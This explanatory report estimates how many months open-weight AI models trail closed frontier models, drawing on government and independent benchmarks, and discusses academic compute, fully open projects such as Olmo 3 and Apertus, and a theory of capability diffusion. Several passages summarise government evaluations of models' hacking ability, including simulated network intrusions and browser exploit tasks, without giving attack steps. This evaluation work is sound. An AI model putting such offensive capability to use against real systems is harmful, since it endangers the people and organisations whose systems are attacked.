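Two government bodies have run their own tests. One, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concentrates on hacking. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November, which put it just under seven months behind.

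The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students sitting an exam. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the older model closest in ability. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. On hacking alone it matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, in agreement with AISI's short tasks.

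Epoch AI has published two narrower estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on an index made only from hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test of visual reasoning that uses 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

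| Measurement | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | Average over scores since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Average over days since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, five subjects | May 2026 | Closest older model to DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| 17 separate benchmarks | around May 2026 | Time between first crossings of each threshold | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) |
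| CAISI, general ability | July 2026 | Closest older model to GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | Closest older model to GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, task length | September 2026 | Ratio of task lengths, converted to months | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, visual reasoning | September 2026 | Scores on one benchmark | about 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
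| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | Time since a closed model had the same score | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 (Ergo) |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case because it has several estimates. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 was about level with two-month-old closed models. DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag in reasoning was three to six months, and CAISI's was eight. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

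V4 came close to the leading model on well-known public tests but was further behind on a private one. It scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 also scored much higher than GLM-5.2.

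Training models to do well on public tests probably explains part of this, and test questions can also end up in the training text by accident. Closed labs train for tests too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively. It therefore thinks its own index understates the lag.

Difficulty explains another part of the difference between public and private results. On three school mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which leaves almost no room to show that one model is better. PortBench still has plenty of room, so it would show a wider gap between the two models even if neither developer had trained for any benchmark. The difference between public and private results therefore doesn't measure only how much developers train for tests.

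Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. Evaluators with private questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, but faults in a host's software can lower the model's scores. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on chips it rented and first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. AISI did not tune its set-up for each open-weight model and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Closed labs have also seen material from some private tests. For example, OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and this access may have helped its models reach high scores early.

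Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Scores on Epoch AI's index have wide margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because the open-weight model may be worse in the other 95%. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the 2026 average lag from four months to six.

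The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up can also determine whether there is any lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released with open weights in July 2024, scored 128, while the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Epoch AI rated the two models on par, but Raschka, who requires an equal or higher score, puts Llama 71 days behind.

An index also averages over skills that developers have copied at very different speeds. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 took first place when developers judged website code without knowing which model had written it. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as writing reports, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead. By the usual Elo formula, it would win

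1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%

of direct comparisons with K3. Finding several facts in a very long text showed a much larger difference, with 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that needs web pages may see no lag at all, while one that needs to search long contracts may see a large one.

The mix of skills that benchmarks test also changes over time. Cloutier and colleagues argue that models from different periods should not all be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits a particular era. A test from 2023 barely distinguishes between models in 2026, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a 2026 test of long programming tasks. Indices address this by linking old and new tests through models scored on both. But if the newer tests reward skills in which closed labs have invested more, the lag will seem to grow even if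 only the tests have changed.

Every estimate in the table counts from the date a closed model became available. The lab had the model before then, so the actual gap between closed and open developers' research is probably longer.

### Months behind and points behind

Open-weight models can trail by a lag in time and a gap in ability, and the two can change separately. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an Epoch AI score of 151.6, 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap to OpenAI's best model rose to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by only three days.

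A developer's gap in points is roughly its lag in months multiplied by the number of points the frontier gains each month. If progress speeds up, the gap can therefore widen while the lag stays the same. In 2023 and early 2024, the frontier moved slowly, so a long lag could mean a small gap. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, released at about the same time as DeepSeek-V2, scored only 128, so another three or four points would have cut DeepSeek's lag from 14 months to almost nothing.

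Neither number shows whether a model can do a particular job. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. They asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 earned 32% of the available credit for partial progress, more than GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet on Raschka's general index, K3 was only 95 days behind at release.

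K3 did better in the simulated attack on a company network. It got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Since July, then, an open-weight model has been able to carry out such an attack, but not reliably. Because K3's overall hacking score came from one benchmark, UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

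The lag also depends on the ability measured. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete software exploits on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had limited Mythos Preview to selected customers. The five-month lag is the time it took for an open-weight model to first have this ability, and GLM-5.3 may not be as good at it as Mythos Preview was.

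CAISI's scale makes it possible to turn a gap into odds. In May it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

times as high. A task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time is one that V4 would be expected to solve about 7% of the time. On much easier tasks both models succeed nearly always, and on much harder ones both nearly always fail.

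Mozilla makes a similar point about task length. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, and Mozilla's ratio implies that the best open-weight model of the period could do the same for tasks of roughly seven hours. A lag matters most for work near the limit of what the best models can do, but Mozilla goes further and concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours and neither will for tasks over twelve. That is too simple, because a model that fails half of its seven-hour tasks is not dependable at them, and the better model will usually fail less often at shorter tasks too.

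### Chinese and American open-weight models

The best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind, so the two countries' best open-weight models were 84 days apart. At release, Kimi was 64 days behind and Ergo 175, a larger difference of 111 days.

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, a Chinese open-weight model released six weeks earlier, by 128 to 125 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3 passed Llama that December with 132. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 141. A Qwen model released 11 days before it scored 146, though the margins of error overlap. Repeating the 17-benchmark comparison with only Chinese open-weight models hardly changes the lag for the period since Llama 3.1, but makes it notably longer before then.

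These comparisons involve very few companies. The American figure for December 2026 depends on one model from Amazon, and the Chinese figure on one from Moonshot. The American companies with the most chips, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell their best models as closed services, so the 84 days reflect which American companies release weights as well as how good American developers are. Distillation from American models may also have shortened the Chinese lag.

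Comparing Chinese models with American ones is different from comparing open models with closed ones. CAISI's charts show the best models from each country, whether or not they are open-weight, and not all Chinese models are. Alibaba, for example, offers some of its Qwen models only as a service. The two comparisons have given similar results in 2026 because the best Chinese models that CAISI tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were both open-weight.

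### Has the lag grown or shrunk since 2023?

The lag is probably shorter than it was in 2023. Open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Since mid-2024, they have usually taken two to eight months to match a new closed model on general tests. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

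The trend since mid-2024 is much less clear. Epoch AI's average lag rose from 3.5 months to four, but the 2026 figure is well within the earlier margin of error, and Epoch AI had changed its method. An average over days includes the waiting time between releases, which an average over scores treats differently. In the threshold comparison across 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew until spring 2026 on both public and private tests.

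A short lag at release can be misleading. R1 matched o1-preview on many tests 130 days after OpenAI released that model. But on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, no open-weight model had fully caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models by August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview. OpenAI had released a better model, o3, in April.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability seems to have shortened. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months by July 2026. AISI's December report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the lag has broadly held since July. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which came out in June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights. The best open-weight model became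 much better at hacking over the same period, so the risk rose even though the lag stayed about the same.

Mozilla's fit points towards further narrowing, since it has open-weight models' task length doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, the ratio of 1.74 would disappear in

log₂(1.74) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months,

and open-weight models would then move ahead. That is a reason to doubt the rates. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and a small error in either doubling time would change the forecast completely.

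No estimate is very precise, because each depends on a handful of releases. If Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights two months later, the lag at release would have been about twice as long. The records also leave out cases where open-weight developers have not yet caught up. On 3 December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knows how long an open-weight developer will need to reach that score. If open-weight developers took two years to copy some new ability, an analyst who looked only at completed cases would miss that lag for most of the two years.

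We can be fairly confident that the best open-weight models of 2026 were months rather than years behind the best released closed models on the abilities people have tested. A change of a month or two from one estimate to the next is too small to count as a trend.

### What the figures leave out

These lags are for the best open-weight model, which nearly always comes from a well-funded company. They would be the same if every university stopped training models. Fully open models are a subset of open-weight models, so the best fully open model cannot be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model, and it is probably further behind. Epoch AI's October 2025 data include Olmo 2, a fully open model from Ai2 and its university partners, but no index score for it.

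The figures also don't apply to people who want to run a model at home, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, which is a better guide for hobbyists than the 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The number of people who use a model also depends on price as well as ability, so a model far behind the frontier can have more users than one close to it. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many customers will accept a model that is half a year behind for a small fraction of the price.

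According to Mozilla, eight of the top ten models by volume on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Its customers have deliberately sought out that choice, however, and its figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from a lab. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. Developers named infrastructure cost as an obstacle (27%) more often than poor performance (17%). For many of them, the months it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one may matter less than the time it takes to get the open-weight model running.

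## What can universities and fully open projects still do?

Universities train very few of the largest models, but they still publish most of the research about them. Hao and colleagues sorted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 by the senior author's employer. They counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions, 1,425 from 163 companies, and 239 from hospitals, independent researchers and others. The counts seem to include about 600 papers that a conference rejected or the authors withdrew. Universities averaged 7.9 papers each and companies 8.7, but Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

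Academics can publish this much with few chips because most of this research starts from a model somebody else has trained. Of the papers, 48.7% dealt with running finished models and 36.1% with post-training. Only 13.3% dealt with pretraining, the only stage where projects used significantly more GPUs. The papers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models.

Groups with more GPUs had more citations and higher acceptance rates at the eight conferences. Citations rose more clearly with the hardware's total speed than with the number of chips. Well-equipped groups also tend to have better-known researchers and more money for staff, so the chips may not be the cause. Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, which makes the connection harder to measure.

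### What academics stopped doing

Academics once trained many of the large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looks at the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

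To find out which subjects academics were leaving, the team counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. Across the 25 largest subfields, a 10% rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone, and in language modelling the fall was 2.76%. These terms are only a rough sign of how much computing a subject needs. The academic-only share also falls whenever a professor adds a company co-author, so part of the decline may reflect collaboration rather than withdrawal.

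Besiroglu and colleagues worried most that if academics could not train large models, fewer people without a commercial interest would be able to check how influential models worked and where they failed.

Later evidence supports part of this warning. Academia produced only one of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025. But academics have kept studying large models, and nearly a third of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined were mainly empirical studies of existing ones. Besiroglu and colleagues had already seen this shift toward existing models begin with Google's BERT. The number of papers using or studying BERT at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Still, academics can't look inside closed models, and they can seldom see the training data of open-weight ones.

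### The models that scientists use

Most of the AI models that researchers in other sciences use are old and small. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models. They used a language model to classify 1.4 million citations, based on the surrounding sentences, as a mention, unchanged use, or adaptation through further training. They then corrected the totals for the classifier's mistakes. Counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated adoption by 160% over the most recent five years.

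By 2024, 1.1% of scientific papers used a foundation model unchanged and 0.3% adapted one, up from 0.06% for the two combined in 2016. The average model was 3.3 years old when a linguistics or chemistry paper using it came out, and 6.0 years old in physics. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average one scientists used. Nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted that year had fewer than a billion parameters.

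Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by much less than three to six years, so a lack of downloadable models can't explain a delay that long. Of the models that scientists have adopted since 2019, 78% are open-weight. Trišović and colleagues suggest that large models cost too much or are too difficult to run. Some of the delay is probably harmless, though. Image models made up 62% of all use, and a small, well-tested one may be all a biologist needs to count cells. The models' ages also include the time scientists took to do the research and publish it.

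Papers that used larger models got more citations, about 1.2 times as many for each tenfold increase in parameters. This may be because richer groups are better able both to run large models and to attract citations. The data end in 2024 and leave out uses that researchers don't cite, such as asking a chatbot for help with code, so scientists may use models closer to the frontier in their daily work than in their publications.

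### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good test of what developers can do with less computing power, because Ai2 published its data, code, intermediate versions and training costs. Ai2 built it with researchers from the University of Washington and several other universities (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP approximation, that took 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third as much as Kimi K2 and less than 1/400 as much as Grok 4.

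Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost $2.75 million. The figure leaves out most of the experiments, which took far more chip-hours than the final runs.

The team kept many experiments small by changing how it measured success. Very small models do no better than chance on many mathematics and programming tests, so their scores can't show which training data is better. Ettinger and colleagues instead took the correct answer to each question and calculated

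bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer) ÷ number of bytes in the answer,

where p(answer) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Better data can lower this number long before the model can solve the problem. The largest of these small-model experiments used a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A university group with eight H100s could run one in about two days.

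The table gives Ai2's test results, in per cent, for an updated version called Olmo 3.1 and other models. K2-V2 comes from an open project called LLM360 and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Model | Type | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Fully open | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 57.5 |
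| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Fully open | 70.3 | 78.4 | 88.4 | 64.0 |
| Apertus Instruct 70B | Fully open | 0.1 | 9.7 | 70.2 | 27.9 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B | Open-weight | 70.9 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student of R1 | Open-weight | 56.3 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 61.8 |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 22.9 | 39.0 | 74.6 | 45.0 |

Olmo 3.1 did better than Qwen 3 on competition mathematics and worse on the other three tests. It was furthest behind on graduate-level science. Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as much text, which probably helped it with questions that depend on knowledge.

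All of these open-weight models are small, so the table doesn't show how far Olmo 3.1 was from the frontier. DeepSeek's full-sized R1 allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 edition of the mathematics contest, and Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% in December 2025. A fully open model thus reached R1's level in mathematics about 11 months later, but it was 14 points below R1 on graduate science.

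Olmo 3 also relied heavily on companies' models. Its first stage of post-training used about 2.25 million examples, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B or DeepSeek's R1 generated many of the reasoning steps in them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated tests to check some of the programs. After this stage, which trained Olmo 3 to imitate other models' reasoning, it scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, compared with its final score of 78.1%. The 66.2% also depends on Ai2's own pretraining.

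When the team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 further on answers from Qwen 3 32B, it got worse. They instead paired each of those answers with a worse one from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo 3 on the pairs with DPO, which raised its AIME score to 70.7%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 72.5%, and another 21 days of it on 224 GPUs brought the score to 78.1%. Those 21 days would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ai2 stopped there for lack of compute, although the model was still improving.

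So a fully open project can get close to open-weight models of the same size for a few million dollars, plus the cost of experiments. It is much less clear what Ai2 could have done if Alibaba and DeepSeek had not released models whose answers it could use.

### Apertus and the Swiss supercomputer

Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train a fully open model with about six times Olmo 3's compute. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, a joint project of EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its main training run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

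The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, and was the largest job Alps had handled. Engineers had to work around a faulty GPU driver, fix an operating-system bug that crashed machines, and move data to faster storage. A public centre can therefore do this kind of engineering, but this one had to learn some of it during the project.

Apertus scored far below Olmo 3.1 in Ai2's tests, even though training it took more compute. The comparison is partly unfair because the Swiss team had not yet trained Apertus with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which matters greatly for competition mathematics. The team also had other goals. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected.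 It also used a training method that stops the model from repeating long passages word for word.

K2-V2 has the same number of parameters as Apertus and was trained on about as many tokens, yet it scored 88.4% on general knowledge, compared with 70.2% for Apertus. Training Apertus also took about twice as much compute as training Kimi K2. A shortage of compute therefore can't be the main reason for Apertus's low scores. The choice of data and the amount of post-training probably matter more, so a government that buys only chips may still get a weak model.

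### How large are the public programmes?

The United States has divided its public computing among many small projects. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that offers researchers computing time and other tools. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Nvidia supplies some of the computing, and each of its allocations provides at least four DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026).

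A DGX machine has eight GPUs, so the smallest of these allocations comes to 32 chips, or about 23,000 chip-hours in a month. If the chips are H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they can do about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in that time. That is roughly half of what the median new pretraining technique of 2025 took to develop, by the trend in Barnett's catalogue. A team could use this much computing to test many post-training ideas, but not to train another Olmo 3, whose 56 days of training took 60 times as many chip-hours.

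If all 900 teams had received an allocation of this size, the total would have been about 21 million chip-hours, enough for two and a half projects like Olmo 3, including the experiments. NSF has to choose between supporting hundreds of small projects and a few large ones, and so far it has mostly chosen the small ones.

New public money is arriving, but it is small next to the labs' budgets. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs. In September it awarded $35 million for a centre in San Diego to run a permanent version of NAIRR. With a related award for a national data platform, the September total is nearly $60 million, according to *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026). Together, the programme and the awards come to nearly $160 million, which is about 28 hours of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026.

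If NSF spent the entire $100 million renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it could pay for about 5,700 of them for one year, or about six for each of 900 teams. The real number would be lower, since the hubs must also pay for data, training and staff.

Access is also uneven. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the share of successful applications fell from 26% to 19%. A researcher may therefore get free computing time but have no money to pay the students who would use it.

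A European country that concentrates its chips in one place can build a machine like Alps, which is far larger than any university cluster listed in Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Those clusters had between 300 and 600 H100s. But OpenAI had roughly 160 times as much computing capacity as Alps at the end of 2025. At the speed of the Apertus run, the whole of Alps would need almost five years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

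### Should universities try to return to the frontier?

Stanford HAI argues that academia must play a leading role in developing the most advanced AI, and that governments should fund that work. Academics can follow ideas with no immediate commercial use, and they have less reason than a company to hide a model's faults. On this view, universities can't fully understand or check the most capable systems if they never build any.

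This would cost far more than any current programme. At the speed of the Apertus run, a training run like Grok 4's would take about 445 million GPU-hours, or $890 million at $2 an hour. Final runs made up 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies Epoch AI studied. If a public lab had similar needs, it would spend $4 billion to $9 billion on compute in total. A large government could afford that, but it would have to keep paying more as the companies moved ahead. The lab would also need training environments and experienced engineers, and it would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

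With cheaper methods, several universities together could pay for a training run like Magic's larger one, which cost about $4 million. They would first have to learn or rediscover the method, and after training they would still need to turn the base model into a useful assistant.

The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing researchers, wants the US government to fund shared computing and long-term research that companies neglect, such as how models learn from little data and why they generalise. Its paper *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) says the government "obviously cannot, and should not, attempt to compete with private industry". The paper's example of such research is reinforcement learning, which Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed decades before it became central to AI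 products. NSF grants supported Barto's work.

More recent cases also support this approach. Stanford's DPO reached Meta's assistant in 11 months, and universities produced seven of the 36 techniques in Barnett's catalogue. But the other 29 came from elsewhere, so companies would still have new ideas if universities stopped supplying them. The approach also does little to reduce the companies' lead, since they can use published ideas too.

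Universities may have a clearer advantage in explaining how models work. Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning improves a model's mathematics even when the rewards are wrong. One possible cause, according to Ettinger and colleagues, is that the model had already seen the test questions in earlier training. Nobody outside the company can check this for an open-weight model whose training data is secret. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, after removing any reinforcement learning problems that also appeared in the earlier training text.

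Ai2 has since released even smaller models for this purpose. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which researchers can study on modest hardware. An earlier family of this kind, Pythia, helped researchers investigate how models memorise text and gain new abilities. But small models can't reveal faults that appear only in large ones. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips just to run Kimi K3, twice as many as the smallest Nvidia allocation provides. So even universities that never try to train a frontier model need more computing power than most of them have.

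Open developers can also work on subjects that companies have little reason to pursue. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested public health, neglected tropical diseases and climate change. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The cash alone is nearly twice what Olmo 3's 56 days of training would cost, so such a project can make real progress on a budget that would be tiny for a leading lab.

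More chips won't help outsiders examine a closed model. For that, Besiroglu and colleagues recommended third-party audits and controlled access for researchers. METR's work with Anthropic shows that such arrangements are possible, but Anthropic kept control of what METR could publish.

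## What follows for how fast capabilities spread?

Training an AI model to any fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that labels photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses these examples to introduce a theory of who gets a new capability and when.

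### How cheaper training spreads a capability

Chips get cheaper and methods get better. Let i be the money a developer spends on training, f_h(i) the number of operations that money buys, and f_a the performance that those operations produce. The performance p is then

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys higher performance, for rich and poor developers alike.

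Pilz and colleagues imagine a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with a particular new ability. After one round of improvements, the leading company can. After another, the second company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then, the leading company has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can reach.

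The length of the delay depends on two numbers. Suppose that effective compute, from chips and methods together, grows g times a year for everyone, and that a follower has 1/r of the leader's. When the leader first has enough for Capability X, the follower still needs r times as much as it has. It gets there after L years, where

g^L = r, and so L = ln r ÷ ln g.

This is the earlier formula for the lag, but without any efficiency advantage for the follower.

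| Leader's compute ÷ follower's (r) | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.05 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 18,000 | 8.9 years | 4.5 years |

The last row compares Grok 4's training run with what a university group could do in 100 days on eight H100s. GPT-3 fits the slower column, because a tenfold fall in price over two years gives a g of √10, or about 3.2. If better methods and larger compute budgets each contributed a factor of three a year, g would be 9.

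How much the lag matters depends on the task. A language model trained with little compute struggles to write coherent sentences, but one trained with enough compute can power a chatbot. The first company to train such a model has the market to itself until others follow. Other tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute hardly helps the leader and everyone else can catch up. In stock trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small lead can be very valuable.

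### Why the measured lags are shorter

The best open-weight models of 2026 are about three to eight months behind the frontier, not one or two years. If effective compute grows ninefold a year (g = 9), a three-month lag means a gap in effective compute of only 9^(3/12), or about 1.7 times, and an eight-month lag means a gap of about 4.3 times. Yet Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

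Published research can't explain the difference by itself, because the theory already assumes that every developer gets every improvement at once. Distillation probably matters more, because the theory assumes that developers have only the abilities they can produce with their own training compute. If distillation cuts the compute needed fourfold, as assumed earlier, the lag for a tenfold compute gap at g = 9 falls from about 13 months to five.

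The compute gap between final training runs may also be smaller than the gap between total R&D budgets. If a leader puts 10% of its R&D compute into final runs and a follower puts in 20%, a tenfold gap in R&D compute becomes a fivefold gap in final runs. That would cut the lag to about nine months. This difference in shares can't explain the fiftyfold gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4, which is already a gap between training runs.

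Some of the difference also comes from measurement. Easy tests understate the gap, and the measured lags exclude the time a closed model spent inside the lab before release.

The theory predicts a constant lag only if everyone's effective compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's grows g₁ times a year and the follower's g₂ times, then after t years the lag is

L = (ln r + t·(ln g₁ − ln g₂)) ÷ ln g₁,

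where r is the gap at the start. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If methods also improve threefold a year, g₁ is 12 for OpenAI and g₂ is 9 for a developer that keeps pace with the world total. The lag then grows by about six weeks every year. For a university group that never gets more chips, g₂ is 3 and the lag grows by almost seven months a year.

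The theory also fails when a method helps larger training runs more, as the Transformer seems to. Suppose a new idea gives the leader a tenfold gain but gives a follower with a tenth of the chips only a fourfold gain. The gap in effective compute widens from a factor of 10 to a factor of 25, and the lag at g = 9 grows from about 13 months to 18. If the idea doesn't help at all at the follower's scale, the follower needs more chips to benefit.

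### From the lab to a home computer

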